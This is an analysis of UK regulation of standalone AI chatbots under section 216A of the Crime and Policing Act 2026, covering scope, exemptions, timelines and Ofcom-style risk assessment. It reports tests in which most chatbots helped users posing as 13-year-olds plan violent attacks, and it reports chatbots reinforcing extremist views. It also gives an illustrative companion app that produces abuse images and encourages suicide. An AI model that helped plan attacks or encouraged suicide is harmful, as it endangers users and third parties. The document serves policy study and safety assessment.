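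Events since April have supported the critics on speed. Ministers resisted immediate duties because they needed to consult, but the formal consultation opened more than seven months after Royal Assent and lasts seven weeks, so it accounts for only a small part of the delay. Ministers may have needed some of the earlier time to prepare good proposals, and the change of department probably slowed them.

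The criticism that Parliament will have too little say over the content is harder to judge before ministers publish a draft. Parliament's inability to amend the draft at the final vote will matter less if ministers keep their promise to share it early and explain it properly. But if they produce it late and without an impact assessment, as Russell said often happens, Parliament's only formal remedy will be to reject the whole set, which would leave standalone chatbots without illegal content duties for longer.

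### What the 2026 Act made a crime

The 2026 Act did not make it an offence to supply a chatbot that produces illegal content, though some legal commentary suggests it did. A note by Wiggin says that the legislation "creates an offence" of making available a chatbot that produces certain content, and lists this alongside the power to amend the Online Safety Act. The bill contained both when it left the Lords in March, but the Act does not include the offences. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, dated 11 June 2026, still discussed them as a proposed amendment six weeks after the bill had become law without them.

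Part of the confusion may come from two other sets of offences in the same legislation, both aimed at AI tools with a particular criminal use. One covers tools that generate child sexual abuse images. According to Hall's note, the bill made it illegal to possess such a tool, but not to possess tools designed to create other illegal content, such as terrorist propaganda. Hansard records that the government made minor changes in early March so that the offence would work consistently across the UK.

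The other concerns "nudification" tools, which alter a picture of a clothed person to make them appear naked. A justice minister, Baroness Levitt, told the Lords on 16 April that the government was criminalising the making, adapting and supplying of these tools. The Lords had also voted to make possession a crime. Their amendment covered software whose primary purpose was to create such images, and any other software that a person kept intending to create them. The government had the amendment removed. Levitt argued that a possession offence would make little difference, because people generally use these tools online and do not possess them in the legal sense.

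The Commons rejected the possession offence because it said the supply offence and the Online Safety Act's illegal content duties together delivered "an effective ban on nudification tools". This was premature for standalone chatbots. Levitt said that chatbots would have to prevent people from making such images or obtaining such tools on their services once they came into the Act's scope, but ministers have not yet made the regulations needed to bring them into scope.

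The supply offence is aimed at providers of apps built to undress people, such as one the man in the earlier example might use on the photograph of his colleague. The provider of a general-purpose chatbot that can make the same picture, but was not built to, is a much less obvious target.

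## Writing the regulations

Standalone chatbots will stay outside the illegal content duties until ministers make regulations under section 216A of the Online Safety Act. The section lists many things the regulations may include but very few they must. On 8 December 2026 the government opened a consultation, *AI chatbots: closing gaps and updating the Online Safety Act's illegal content duties*, on how to use this freedom.

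### What ministers can change

Under section 216A in Part 17 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the secretary of state can amend any provision of the Online Safety Act to reduce the risk of harm to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content, or the risk from people using AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences.

The power over criminal use lets ministers require providers to reduce the risk that a chatbot helps someone commit a crime, even when the content it produces is legal. For example, someone planning an attack might ask when a railway station is busiest. The answer would be lawful, so a duty limited to illegal content would not cover it.

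An AI service is an internet service that can produce AI-generated content, or has a part that can, however little of its content comes from AI. This includes a standalone chatbot, a photo-editing site with one generative tool, and a news site that adds AI summaries to its articles. The definition applies whether or not users can search the web or share content, which is what decides most cases today. Section 216A does not define "AI-generated", so ministers will have to decide whether the term includes translation tools, predictive text and customer service bots that follow a script.

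Ministers can give providers of AI services any or all of the illegal content duties that user-to-user or search services already have, or write "corresponding or similar" ones. The existing duties include assessing and reducing risk, handling reports and complaints, keeping records, and having regard to users' freedom of expression and privacy. Ministers could therefore copy the duties on risk and leave out the safeguards for expression and privacy.

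They can also extend the proactive duties, which now apply only to priority offences, to all illegal AI-generated content.

Ministers can also impose duties on AI services to tackle fraudulent advertisements, even those written by a human, similar to the duties on the largest social networks and search engines. The regulations could therefore cover a scam investment advertised beside a chatbot's answers. Ministers can require providers to report AI-generated child sexual abuse material, as user-to-user and search services must do for such material on their services.

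Ministers can allow Ofcom to charge providers fees, demand information from them, investigate and fine them, and issue notices about terrorism and child sexual abuse content. They can also require Ofcom to include AI services in its register of risks, and let it write guidance or a code of practice for those services.

If ministers regulate services based overseas, they must include tests of a service's links with the UK, equivalent to the tests for user-to-user and search services. The *Delegated powers memorandum* (Home Office, Ministry of Justice and technology department, 2026) mentions only the test for services that people in the UK can use and that present a material risk of significant harm to them. Section 216A also requires equivalents of the tests for services with a significant number of UK users and for services that target the UK. The risk test would probably become more useful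 for chatbots, because it now counts only harm from user-generated or search content, whereas an equivalent for AI services could count harm from a user's private conversation with one.

### Where the power stops

Regulations under section 216A must be for, or connected with, reducing harm from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI services for priority offences. Ministers therefore can't use the section to regulate a chatbot simply because it is bad for people. For example, a companion chatbot that tells a lonely teenager that nobody else understands them may do real damage, but its messages are probably not illegal and probably don't help anyone commit an offence.

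The ban on amending the Act's section on "harm" supports this limit. That section defines harm as physical or psychological harm, and section 216A allows regulations only to reduce risks of harm. A minister who could redefine harm could therefore widen the power to make regulations.

Section 216A gives ministers more freedom than the government's memorandum suggests. The memorandum describes the power as "appropriately constrained and predictable" because any new duties would be the same as existing ones or similar to them. But the section uses the word "includes" to introduce the list of duties that ministers can copy, so the list is not exhaustive. A minister could try to impose a different kind of duty as long as it served one of the permitted purposes, and a court could quash regulations that served none of them.

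The phrase "internet service" sets another limit. Some developers publish models that anyone can download and run on their own computer. A person who does this with an image generator is not using an internet service to make the pictures, so the duties listed in section 216A would not apply. Ministers might still be able to regulate the developer under the general wording of the power, but their legal basis would be weaker. Rules for online services may therefore lead some determined offenders to use software they can run at home.

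Much of AI policy falls outside the section 216A power. For example, a general rule requiring labels on AI-generated content would be hard to justify under it, because the rule would apply mostly to lawful material. Illingworth (2026), in *The UK Government Asked 14,000 Children About AI. It Ignored Their Answer*, reports that young people at seven government events asked for compulsory labels more often than for anything else. The government has given labelling to a separate taskforce, chaired by Professor John Collomosse, which it announced on the same day as the chatbot consultation. The taskforce can only make recommendations.

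### The separate power over children's use of chatbots

The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 gives ministers a different power, which lets them restrict children's access to lawful content and to particular features of a service. In the spring, while both powers were still before Parliament, CMS described them as ways to fast-track changes to the law. The children's power followed a consultation, *Growing Up in the Online World*, which ran from March to May. According to Illingworth, the consultation drew over 116,000 responses, and the government replied on 7 August with a plan to ban under-16s from social media from spring 2027.

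Chatbots are part of the same programme. *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in June that the restrictions were expected to extend beyond social media. The plans for under-18s now include a ban on sexual interactions with chatbots and compulsory breaks in use, according to *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (The News International, 2026).

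Ministers could not easily have done either under section 216A, because sexual role-play in writing is generally lawful, and so is talking to a chatbot for five hours. The planned limits therefore address some of the harms that Baroness Kidron said the government's clause left out, though only for children.

Suppose a 15-year-old and a 30-year-old use the same companion app, and it encourages both to commit suicide. Regulations under section 216A could require the provider to reduce that risk for both. If the app also engages them in sexual role-play and keeps them talking all evening, only the 15-year-old would have any protection from this, under the children's rules. Those rules depend on the provider knowing which users are children, so they will probably require some form of age check. An illegal content duty would still protect users whose age the provider has got wrong.

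The children's rules may also come first, because the Act they are made under sets a deadline for regulations and section 216A does not. The provider of a standalone chatbot could therefore have to interrupt a teenager's conversation for a break before it has to assess whether the chatbot can produce child sexual abuse images.

### Which services to cover

The government has decided to close the gap in the law and is now consulting on how to do it, according to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026). Most of the published argument about its options predates the consultation.

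The narrowest option would be to cover only chatbots that hold conversations. This would keep the promise of February 2026, and providers of other AI tools would have no new costs. However, coverage would still depend on a tool's design, though on a different feature than before. Many image generators have only a box for a description and a button, so the man who wanted a picture of his colleague without clothes could use one of those instead.

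Ministers seem to favour a wider scope. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, the consultation extends to generators of images, video and audio, and to tools that carry out tasks for users. The News International also lists code generators and describes the intended scope as "user-facing" generative AI services. It would be strange to leave out image generators when sexualised images caused the scandal, or audio generators when cloned voices are an obvious tool for fraud.

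Code generators are a less obvious choice, because computer code is rarely illegal in itself and a duty limited to illegal content would seldom apply. The stronger reason for covering them is that a fraudster can use one to copy a bank's website, which would come under the power over criminal use. However, the code for a fake login page looks much like the code for a real one. A provider could look for signs of fraud in the request, such as the name of a bank that the user does not appear to work for, but blocking such requests would also stop some honest web designers and security testers.

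The problem is greater with agents, which are tools that act on a user's behalf. An agent told to find buyers for stolen card details might search forums, write messages, open accounts and arrange payment. Each piece of text might not be illegal content when read alone. The harm comes from the whole sequence of actions, some of which take place on other companies' services. Those companies may have their own duties, but each sees only its part, while the agent's provider may be able to see the whole sequence. That is a good reason for the regulations to include agents. It is also a reason to write the duties for agents around criminal use, since a duty to check each piece of content would miss harm that comes from the sequence.

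The widest option would be to regulate everything that meets the definition of an AI service. This would leave few gaps, but it would also cover a grocery site with a recipe assistant or a word processor with a rewriting tool. Ofcom already has more than 100,000 services to oversee, and if ministers add more low-risk ones, it will spend more of its time telling small businesses what they have to do.

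Limiting the scope to user-facing services also affects which company in the supply chain has the duties. A small firm might build a companion app on a model rented from a large developer. The firm decides how the companion behaves and deals with the users, so it can add filters and respond to complaints. But it did not train the model and may know little about what the developer found in testing. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, argues in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that deploy their systems. It wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

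That principle does not always put the duty on the developer. If the small firm instructs its companion never to refuse a request, the firm is best placed to prevent any illegal content that results, but if the model makes abuse images despite the firm's precautions, the developer is. Ministers could put duties on both, because a model that a developer rents out over the internet may itself be an AI service. At the least, they could require the developer to give the firm enough information for a proper risk assessment. If they regulate only the app, the developer may have no duty, even though it has the most knowledge and money.

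### A new category of AI services

Once ministers have chosen the services, they need to decide how the Act will cover them. One way is to amend the definitions so that a standalone chatbot counts as a user-to-user service or a search service, which section 216A expressly allows. This would be the shortest change to draft, and providers could refer to existing codes and guidance.

However, those codes were designed for other kinds of service, such as social networks and search engines. A social network can remove a post before more people see it, and a search engine can move a page down its results. A standalone chatbot has no post to remove or page to demote, and the only intended reader has usually read an answer before anyone reports it.

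Reuters reports that the government instead proposes a new category of AI services that Ofcom would oversee. Ministers could then define terms such as "user" and "content" for conversations with a machine without changing what they mean for social networks. A new category would also make it easier to give AI services their own code of practice. But lawyers and Ofcom would have less experience to draw on, and providers would have to work out the boundary between the new category and the existing ones.

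The effect of the regulations depends largely on whether the new category includes chatbots that the Act already covers. Reuters describes the plan as extending the Act to AI services that it does not currently regulate. If the category covered only those services, an assistant that searches the web would remain a search service, and its provider might still have duties over only some of its answers. That would not achieve the consistent protection from illegal content that the department says it wants.

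Ministers have at least two ways round this. They could move all generative AI services from the existing categories into the new one, since section 216A allows them to exclude AI services from the current definitions. Or they could divide a service into parts, as the Act already does for social networks with a search engine. Moving every AI service would apply the same rules to each answer wherever it came from, but it would disrupt providers that have been complying since 2025. Dividing services would cause less disruption but leave many of the disputes about which rules apply to which part of an answer.

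The second approach also needs a rule for conversations with characters that users have created. Ofcom and its critics disagree about whether a character's private replies count as user-generated content. If the regulations treated all of a model's replies as AI-generated content, regardless of who designed the character, the provider would have a duty over them and the disagreement would matter much less.

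### Exemptions and thresholds

Ministers will have a greater need for exemptions if the regulations have a wider scope. They can exempt particular kinds of AI service from particular duties, or set threshold conditions that a service must meet before the rules apply. The memorandum says this will keep the regulations "targeted and proportionate", and The News International reports that the government favours targeted exemptions.

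A threshold based on the number of users is simple to apply and spares small companies, but it is a poor measure of danger. An app built to produce sexual images of real people may have only a few thousand users and do more harm per user than the largest assistants. Even a low threshold would give its operator a reason to launch several small apps instead of one large one.

Exempting services by purpose is more promising. A railway company's chatbot that answers questions about tickets presents little risk, since few people would use it to plan a fraud. But if it is built on a general-purpose model, users may be able to get it to discuss other subjects. An exemption could apply only if the company has taken reasonable steps to confine the chatbot to its purpose, though checking this would take some of the effort the exemption was meant to save.

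A third model is the Act's existing exemptions, which cover internal business tools and some services that public bodies or schools provide. Extending these to chatbots would avoid treating a staff-only assistant more strictly than a staff-only message board. The case for exempting schools is weaker, because an AI tutor can produce illegal material by itself, while a message board carries what pupils and teachers write.

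Ministers can exempt a service from specified duties, so they could require every provider to carry out a short risk assessment and impose the other duties only where it shows a real risk. A provider can hardly know that its chatbot is low-risk without assessing it. But thousands of harmless businesses would have to do the paperwork, and a careless provider's own judgment of its risk would stand until Ofcom checked it.

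### Duties written for AI services

Ministers could copy the existing duties almost word for word or adapt them. The memorandum favours "more tailored duties" because chatbots work differently from search engines and social networks. It also says the details were left out of the 2026 Act partly because the government did not yet have the evidence about which measures work.

Copying would let providers with several kinds of service follow one set of rules. The case for adapting is that a chatbot's provider can act earlier than a social network can. The chatbot's provider can change the model's training, refuse a request, check an answer before the user sees it or stop an account that keeps asking for abuse images. A duty built around removing content after someone reports it would make little use of these options.

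It makes sense for the regulations to cover all illegal content, not only priority offences. A social network can wait for someone to report less serious material and still protect most of its users by removing it then. In a private conversation with a chatbot, the user may be the only person who could report the material and may have asked for it, so a duty triggered by reports would rarely apply.

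The objection is that providers would have to make many more legal judgements. The Act lists its priority offences, but the other offences it covers are broader and less familiar. A company unsure of the law is likely to refuse anything that looks risky, including lawful requests from novelists, historians or people seeking advice about abuse they have suffered. Ministers could partly address this by requiring proactive measures for a few additional offences that chatbots are especially likely to involve, rather than for every offence the Act covers.

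Ministers also have to deal with intention, whichever offences they choose. Many crimes depend on what somebody meant, and a model cannot have intent in law. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* points out that services need to act only on content that meets the definition of illegal content. If a chatbot's answer cannot meet that definition, the duty does not apply to it.

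Section 216A allows ministers to amend any provision that mentions a bot or an automated tool, which should be enough to settle the question of intent. In March, Lord Clement-Jones asked for regulations that did not require proof of human intent. The regulations could treat a chatbot's answer as if a person had written and sent it. That rule would be easy to apply, but it would catch a threatening letter that a crime writer had requested for a novel. The regulations could instead consider what the user appeared to want, which would be fairer to the crime writer but easier for users to exploit by lying about their purpose.

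The regulations could also reduce users' privacy, because the more a provider must do to detect criminal use, the more it will read or scan conversations in which people discuss their health, marriages and debts. Ministers can limit this by copying the Act's duty to have regard to privacy and by favouring measures that change the model's behaviour over ones that record what users say. Some monitoring may still be unavoidable, because a crime carried out by an agent may be visible only across a series of requests.

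### From consultation to enforceable duties

The consultation closes on 26 January 2027. The department says the government will then consider the responses and lay regulations before Parliament during 2027, but does not give a month. Ministers have promised to show some MPs and peers a draft before laying it, and can make the regulations only after both Houses approve them.

The regulations may bring in the duties in stages, since the department refers to what providers will have to do once services are "fully in scope". Before most of the duties begin, Ofcom will probably need to write risk assessment guidance and a code of practice. It must consult on a code and submit it to the secretary of state, who lays it before Parliament. Either House then has 40 days to reject it.

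The Online Safety Act, which received Royal Assent on 26 October 2023, gives an idea of how long this takes. In its 2024 open letter, Ofcom said that the first duties would start in December 2024, when it published its final guidance and codes on illegal content. The duties to prevent illegal content became enforceable in March 2025, as the law firm Bates Wells notes, almost 17 months after Royal Assent.

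Sir Ian Cheshire, Ofcom's chair, defended that delay to MPs in October 2026 (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026). He said Ofcom had spent a year and a half writing codes, and that without a code it could not measure what companies were doing or "get to enforcement". By then, Ofcom had about 450 new people working on online safety.

If both Houses approved the chatbot regulations in July 2027 and Ofcom again needed 17 months, the duties would become enforceable around December 2028, almost three years after the government promised to "move fast". A vote at the end of 2027 would push the date into 2029.

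Ofcom may be quicker this time, because it no longer has to recruit its staff or invent its methods, and it can adapt its existing material on illegal content. It can also begin work before the votes, once ministers have decided on the main points. But its more recent package of additional safety measures still took more than 16 months, although it amended four existing codes and added only one new one. Ofcom opened the consultation on 30 June 2025, and the results went to Parliament on 16 November 2026, according to Murray's *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026). A code for AI services would be largely new, and Ofcom would have to write it while also implementing the under-16s' social media ban.

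Ministers could shorten the wait by requiring risk assessments first, as the Online Safety Act did, so that providers had to look for problems while Ofcom finished the code. They could also start the main duties before the code is ready, because section 216A allows Ofcom to issue a code but does not make the duties depend on it. Providers would then have to decide what was enough, and Ofcom would find it harder to prove that they had done too little. That may be justified for the most serious and best understood risks, such as child sexual abuse images. It would be much harder to justify for agents, because there is no agreed good practice for them yet.

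## Assessing the risk of illegal output

Providers of user-to-user and search services must assess the risk of illegal content on their services, and their other illegal content duties build on the result. For example, section 10 of the Online Safety Act 2023 requires a user-to-user provider to reduce the risk of criminal use identified in its latest assessment, so a risk the assessment missed may go unaddressed. Providers of standalone chatbots do not yet have to do this assessment. If ministers use section 216A to require it, the new rules will probably be based on the existing ones and Ofcom's guidance.

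### What a provider must assess

Section 9 of the Online Safety Act 2023 sets out the risk assessment for user-to-user services. The provider must consider how likely users are to encounter illegal content, how likely people are to use the service to commit or facilitate a priority offence, and how serious the harm would be. It must also consider who uses the service, what they do on it, which features add to the risk, and how its business model and existing safeguards affect that risk.

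Section 26 of the Online Safety Act 2023 requires search services to assess fewer risks than section 9 requires of user-to-user services. It covers the risk that users encounter illegal material in search results, but not the risk that the service is used for crime. If ministers copied section 26 for standalone chatbots, providers would not have to consider whether a chatbot helps people plan attacks or frauds. Section 9 is the better model, even though standalone chatbots do not connect users with each other.

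Both sections require the assessment to be "suitable and sufficient". According to Ofcom's *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026), this means it must cover everything on the relevant list, be specific to the service and reflect the risks accurately. Ofcom recommends a four-step process. Providers can use another method, but they must still reach a separate conclusion on each kind of priority illegal content and justify it.

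The first step is to identify the risks. The Act lists over 130 priority offences, which Ofcom groups into 18 kinds:

- terrorism
- child sexual exploitation and abuse
- hate
- harassment, stalking, threats and abuse
- controlling or coercive behaviour
- intimate image abuse
- extreme pornography
- sexual exploitation of adults
- human trafficking
- unlawful immigration
- fraud and financial offences
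- proceeds of crime
- drugs and psychoactive substances
- firearms, knives and other weapons
- encouraging or assisting suicide and serious self-harm
- foreign interference
- animal cruelty
- cyberflashing (sending someone a picture of genitals, for example to cause distress)

User-to-user services must also give separate ratings to abuse images, links to such images and grooming. Less serious offences need only one collective rating, based on what the provider knows or has reason to suspect. The provider then checks its service against Ofcom's risk profiles, which list features that Ofcom has linked to particular harms.

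In the second step, the provider gathers evidence and rates each kind of content as high, medium, low or negligible risk, allowing for any safeguards it can show are working. In the third, it chooses safety measures, puts them in place and records what it has done. In the fourth, it reports the findings to the people who run the company, monitors whether the measures work and keeps the assessment up to date.

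### Evidence and risk levels

Ofcom expects every provider to consider "core" evidence: the risk profile, users' complaints, data about users, past incidents and the performance of existing safeguards. A provider should add "enhanced" evidence, such as product tests, moderation results, expert advice or an outside audit, if the core evidence is inconclusive or the provider has found several risk factors for a harm. Ofcom also generally expects enhanced evidence from services with more than 7 million UK users.

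Product testing should probably be core evidence for chatbot providers of any size, because users seldom complain about illegal material they asked for.

The risk rating combines likelihood and impact. Evidence of a substantial amount of illegal content normally means high risk, even if the provider has safeguards. A severe impact on a small number of people can also mean high risk. A service with between 700,000 and 7 million monthly UK users is more likely to have a medium impact, and one with more users is more likely to have a high impact, but Ofcom does not treat size alone as a strong indicator. In one of Ofcom's hypothetical examples, a support forum for people with suicidal thoughts has only 50,000 UK users, but the provider rates it high risk because users have reported many posts encouraging suicide.

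To rate a risk as negligible, a provider needs evidence that the harm is impossible or extremely unlikely. If the evidence leaves the risk level unclear, Ofcom expects the provider to choose the higher level. Providers have a reason to choose the lower one, since some measures in Ofcom's codes apply only to services with a medium or high risk of a particular harm.

### Applying the assessment to standalone chatbots

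Much of this process would work for a standalone chatbot with little change. The provider could use the same list of harms, the same four risk levels and most of the same evidence. Ofcom also asks every user-to-user service to consider its business model, its commercial position and the characteristics of its users, and these matter at least as much for chatbots. For example, a companion app may earn more the longer people talk to it, and a start-up may gain users faster than it can hire safety staff.

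Ofcom's more specific risk factors fit chatbots badly. Ofcom asks user-to-user providers about features such as group messages, livestreaming and reposting, but not about generative AI. It links 13 specific factors to the encouragement of suicide. A companion app that offers only conversation with a chatbot would probably have none of them, although a long private conversation with a lonely person is an obvious setting for this harm. Ofcom says more risk factors ordinarily mean a higher likelihood, so the app's provider would get a falsely reassuring result if it relied on counting them.

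Some of the questions about impact also assume that users share content with each other. A provider has to consider how widely and quickly illegal content could spread, but a chatbot's answer may never leave the conversation. The danger is that the chatbot gives the same illegal content to thousands of people separately. It would be more useful to measure how reliably users can get the chatbot to repeat an answer than how far a single answer spreads.

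Ofcom's table for grooming has a similar limitation, because it is based on whether users can communicate one-to-one with children. Users of a standalone chatbot cannot, but the chatbot itself might engage a child in sexual conversation or advise an adult on how to approach a child. The table for child abuse images suits chatbots better, because it covers services on which users can have images "generated, uploaded or shared".

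### What tests of real chatbots have found

The Center for Countering Digital Hate worked with CNN to test ten chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. It published the results on 11 March 2026. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland, according to The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026). Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that they ran 18 scenarios in November and December 2025, including school shootings, political assassinations and the bombing of synagogues. Gizmodo reports 720 responses in total, with two attempts at each combination of conditions.

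Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Perplexity helped in all of its responses and Meta AI in 97%. DeepSeek ended some advice about long-range rifles with "Happy (and safe) shooting!" Claude and My AI refused most of the time, and Claude also discouraged the user in 76% of its responses. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases.

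Gizmodo describes My AI as a "wrapper" for ChatGPT, yet My AI usually refused and ChatGPT usually helped. The two may have used different versions of the model, but an app's own instructions and filters can also change how a model behaves. A company that rents a model therefore needs to test its own service rather than rely on results from the developer or another customer.

The test is better evidence about criminal use than about illegal content, because describing a rifle or giving the address of a politician's office is normally lawful. A user-to-user provider would have to consider under section 9 whether such answers could facilitate a priority offence.

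The results also do not show how often chatbots help would-be attackers in ordinary use. That depends on the number of conversations, the share in which someone asks for such help and the share of those requests that the chatbot fulfils. The researchers measured only the last of these, using scenarios they chose themselves and an average of 72 responses per chatbot. Even if a chatbot had refused all 72 times, its true failure rate on similar requests could have been about 4%. The models are now a year old, so a provider would need to repeat the test on its current model.

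In July 2026, ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism, published *Radicalisation in closed loops*, a study of whole conversations with general-purpose and companion chatbots on antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. The study divides radicalisation into three phases: priming a user for extremist ideas, reinforcing those ideas and escalating towards action. It examines whether the chatbots' replies started, interrupted, sustained or intensified a harmful conversation.

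This design suits companion apps, because a chatbot that refuses a blunt request may still agree with a user a little more with each reply. It is harder to use in an illegal content assessment because much extremist and misogynistic speech is lawful, so a provider would have to separate replies that might amount to an offence from those that were merely objectionable.

### Testing for images that are illegal to make

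A provider can test whether its chatbot gives advice about weapons by asking for some. It cannot safely do the same for child abuse images, because making one is a crime in the UK even if AI generates it and no real child is involved. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, wrote that the law either blocked companies from testing for these images, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, or exposed them to significant legal risk if they did. Companies therefore could not tell when their safeguards had failed or check that a fix had worked.

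The 2026 Act allows ministers to make regulations creating a defence for authorised testers. The secretary of state could then authorise people to carry out tests that would otherwise involve specified offences. The government first planned the defence only for child abuse images. Hanson said it had extended the power to other child abuse material, such as advice on grooming, and to extreme pornography and intimate images.

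The defence does not let every provider test. According to Hansard, the government told peers in November 2025 that testers would have to meet strict conditions, and that the regulations could make breaking them an offence. Both Houses would also have to approve the regulations. MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025) reports that the government named the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, as a possible tester.

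Strict conditions make sense, because someone who wanted abuse images could otherwise claim to be testing a model. But if ministers authorise only a few outside organisations, a small company may have to wait for a test before it can complete a reliable assessment. Authorising developers as well would let them check each new version themselves, but more people would produce the images and the government would have more testers to supervise.

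Ofcom is in a better position, because section 214 of the Online Safety Act 2023 gives it a defence to the offences concerning indecent photographs of children. It also has a defence to the new offence in section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which concerns tools that generate abuse images and was not yet in force in August 2026. Once the section is in force, a tester who retrained a model to see how easily it could produce such images might commit the offence by adapting the model, even before generating an image.

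A provider without authorisation can still look for weaknesses indirectly. It can disconnect the image model and check whether its filters stop requests for abuse images, search the training data for known examples, or study past failures. None of these methods shows what the complete system would produce if someone got past the filters.

### A worked assessment of a companion app

The example in this section is an adults-only companion app with 400,000 monthly UK users. It chats by text and generates pictures, some of them sexual, but does not accept photographs, search the web or let users share anything with each other. Its provider has no illegal content duties today, so the assessment below assumes that ministers have applied the section 9 duty to such apps and that Ofcom has kept its present risk levels. All the figures are illustrative.

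| Harm | Illustrative evidence | Likelihood | Impact | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse images | 1,900 blocked requests in a year; 14 images that passed the filters, spread over ten months | High | High | High |
| Intimate images of real people | 3,000 requests a month; filters missed 5 of 1,000 test requests; model could draw 1 in 5 celebrities recognisably | Low | High | Medium |
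| Encouragement of suicide | 3 encouraging replies in 600 long test conversations; 1,200 users a month mention suicidal thoughts | Medium | High | High |

Ofcom would normally expect the provider to rate the risk of child abuse images as high rather than medium, because it counts small numbers of images over a long period as a significant presence. The provider's filters stopped more than 99% of the known requests, but that figure does not measure how many images the provider failed to find. The harm is severe even when the app invents the child, and worse when it copies a real one. The government's factsheet on the Crime and Policing Act 2026 says that the Internet Watch Foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, an increase of over 26,000% in a year.

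For intimate images, the provider cannot test its service by asking for naked pictures of celebrities, because making one without consent is an offence. In the example, the provider instead lawfully sent requests through the filters with the image model disconnected, and separately asked the model for clothed portraits. If the weaknesses these tests found are independent, about one request in 1,000 would succeed, or three a month.

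The likelihood is low, but each picture could seriously harm someone who has never used the app. Ofcom says that even a few instances rule out a low rating if the harm is severe. Ofcom could argue for a high rating, but medium is defensible because the app does not accept photographs, which makes it hard to produce a picture of a private individual such as a colleague.

The provider also has to decide which category of illegal content to record this risk under. Ofcom's guidance lists sharing an intimate image and threatening to share one as the priority offences for intimate image abuse, but not making one. A picture that stays in a private session might therefore belong under other illegal content. But if a user is likely to post it elsewhere, the app may facilitate the sharing offence, so the provider should record that risk under intimate image abuse.

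The suicide rating is based on the assumption that the regulations treat a chatbot's message as if a person had written it. One in every 200 test conversations failed, which suggests about six replies a month that encourage suicide if each user who mentions suicidal thoughts has one such conversation. The estimate is rough, because real users may talk for longer than the testers did or describe their feelings less directly. The risk should be rated high even though the likelihood is only medium, because the possible result is a death and people who turn to a companion app may have nobody else to challenge what it says.

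These conclusions would change little if the app had 40,000 users instead of 400,000. The provider might then expect about one encouraging reply every two months, and would still find it hard to justify calling the risk low.

### Records and reassessment

The provider has to write the assessment down. Ofcom expects the record to name the person responsible and whoever approved it, and to list the risk factors, the evidence and the reasons for each risk level. It should also explain which existing safeguards lowered a rating and how the provider knows they work. For the companion app, this would include the test requests, the version of the model and the method for finding failures.

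Providers have three months after launching a covered service to complete their first assessment, according to Ofcom's *Illegal content duties under the Online Safety Act* (2026). A provider with several services must assess each one separately. The Act requires providers to keep the assessment up to date, including when Ofcom makes a significant change to a relevant risk profile. Ofcom recommends a review at least once a year.

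A provider must carry out a further assessment before making any significant change to the service's design or operation. If the companion app's provider wanted to let users upload photographs, it would first have to reconsider the medium rating for intimate images, because users could then upload pictures of people they know. New features, changes to content rules, a different way of making money and cuts to safety staff can all count as significant. Routine changes do not, but a fairly small change can be significant on a large service.

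Ofcom does not say in its guidance whether replacing a chatbot's underlying model is a significant change, which would require a new risk assessment. One of its examples of a significant change is a new machine-learning model in a system that recommends posts, and a new language model can change a chatbot's behaviour at least as much. A company that rents its model would find it difficult to meet this duty if the developer updated the model without warning. The company could ask the developer for notice of changes, or use a fixed version until it had tested the next one.

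### How poor assessments fail

A provider can complete every part of Ofcom's process and still produce a poor assessment. It might count risk factors without looking at what users do, or copy a rating from one of Ofcom's examples despite Ofcom's warning against doing so. It might give one rating to the whole service, so that a low risk of fraud hides a high risk of abuse images. Or it might rely on a filter without checking how often the filter fails.

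Assumptions about users cause similar problems. One of Ofcom's examples is a social network with a minimum age of 16 that younger children are known to use. The provider has received few reports of grooming, but police cases and outside experts show that it happens there, so the provider rates the risk as high. A chatbot company could underestimate its own risk by treating its terms of service as proof that it has no child users.

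Ofcom can require a provider to hand over its assessment, and some faults would be visible from the document alone. A record last updated before the launch of image generation suggests that the provider did not reassess in time. Identical wording for several apps suggests that the provider did not assess each one, and a low risk rating with no test results or complaints data suggests that it guessed.

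Other faults appear only when Ofcom compares the record with outside evidence. If the provider of the companion app had rated the encouragement of suicide as low risk, a journalist's test or a bereaved family's complaint could show that the app does encourage it. A few bad answers would not prove that the assessment was inadequate, since even a careful provider will miss some. Ofcom would have a stronger case if the failure was easy to reproduce, or if the provider's own staff had already found it and left it out of the assessment.

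Ofcom will not see most assessments unless it asks for them. Only providers of Category 1 and Category 2A services must send Ofcom a copy and publish a summary. If ministers do not create a similar duty for the riskiest AI services, a small companion app could keep a poor assessment on file for years before anyone outside the company reads it.

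## Preventing, removing and reporting illegal content

Once the provider of a user-to-user or search service has assessed its risks, the Online Safety Act requires it to keep illegal content away from users, remove what gets through and let people report it. These duties don't yet cover standalone chatbots, and several would need adapting to suit a private conversation.

### What the safety duties require

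Section 10 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* contains the duties for user-to-user services. A provider must use proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering priority illegal content, and to reduce the risks of crime and harm identified in its latest assessment. It must also run systems designed to minimise how long priority illegal content stays on the service, and to take down any illegal content, priority or not, swiftly once the provider learns of it.

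The "prevent" duty requires providers only to use proportionate measures. Proportionality depends mainly on the findings of the risk assessment and on the provider's size and capacity. The measures can concern almost any part of the business, including feature design, user blocking, user support and staff policies.

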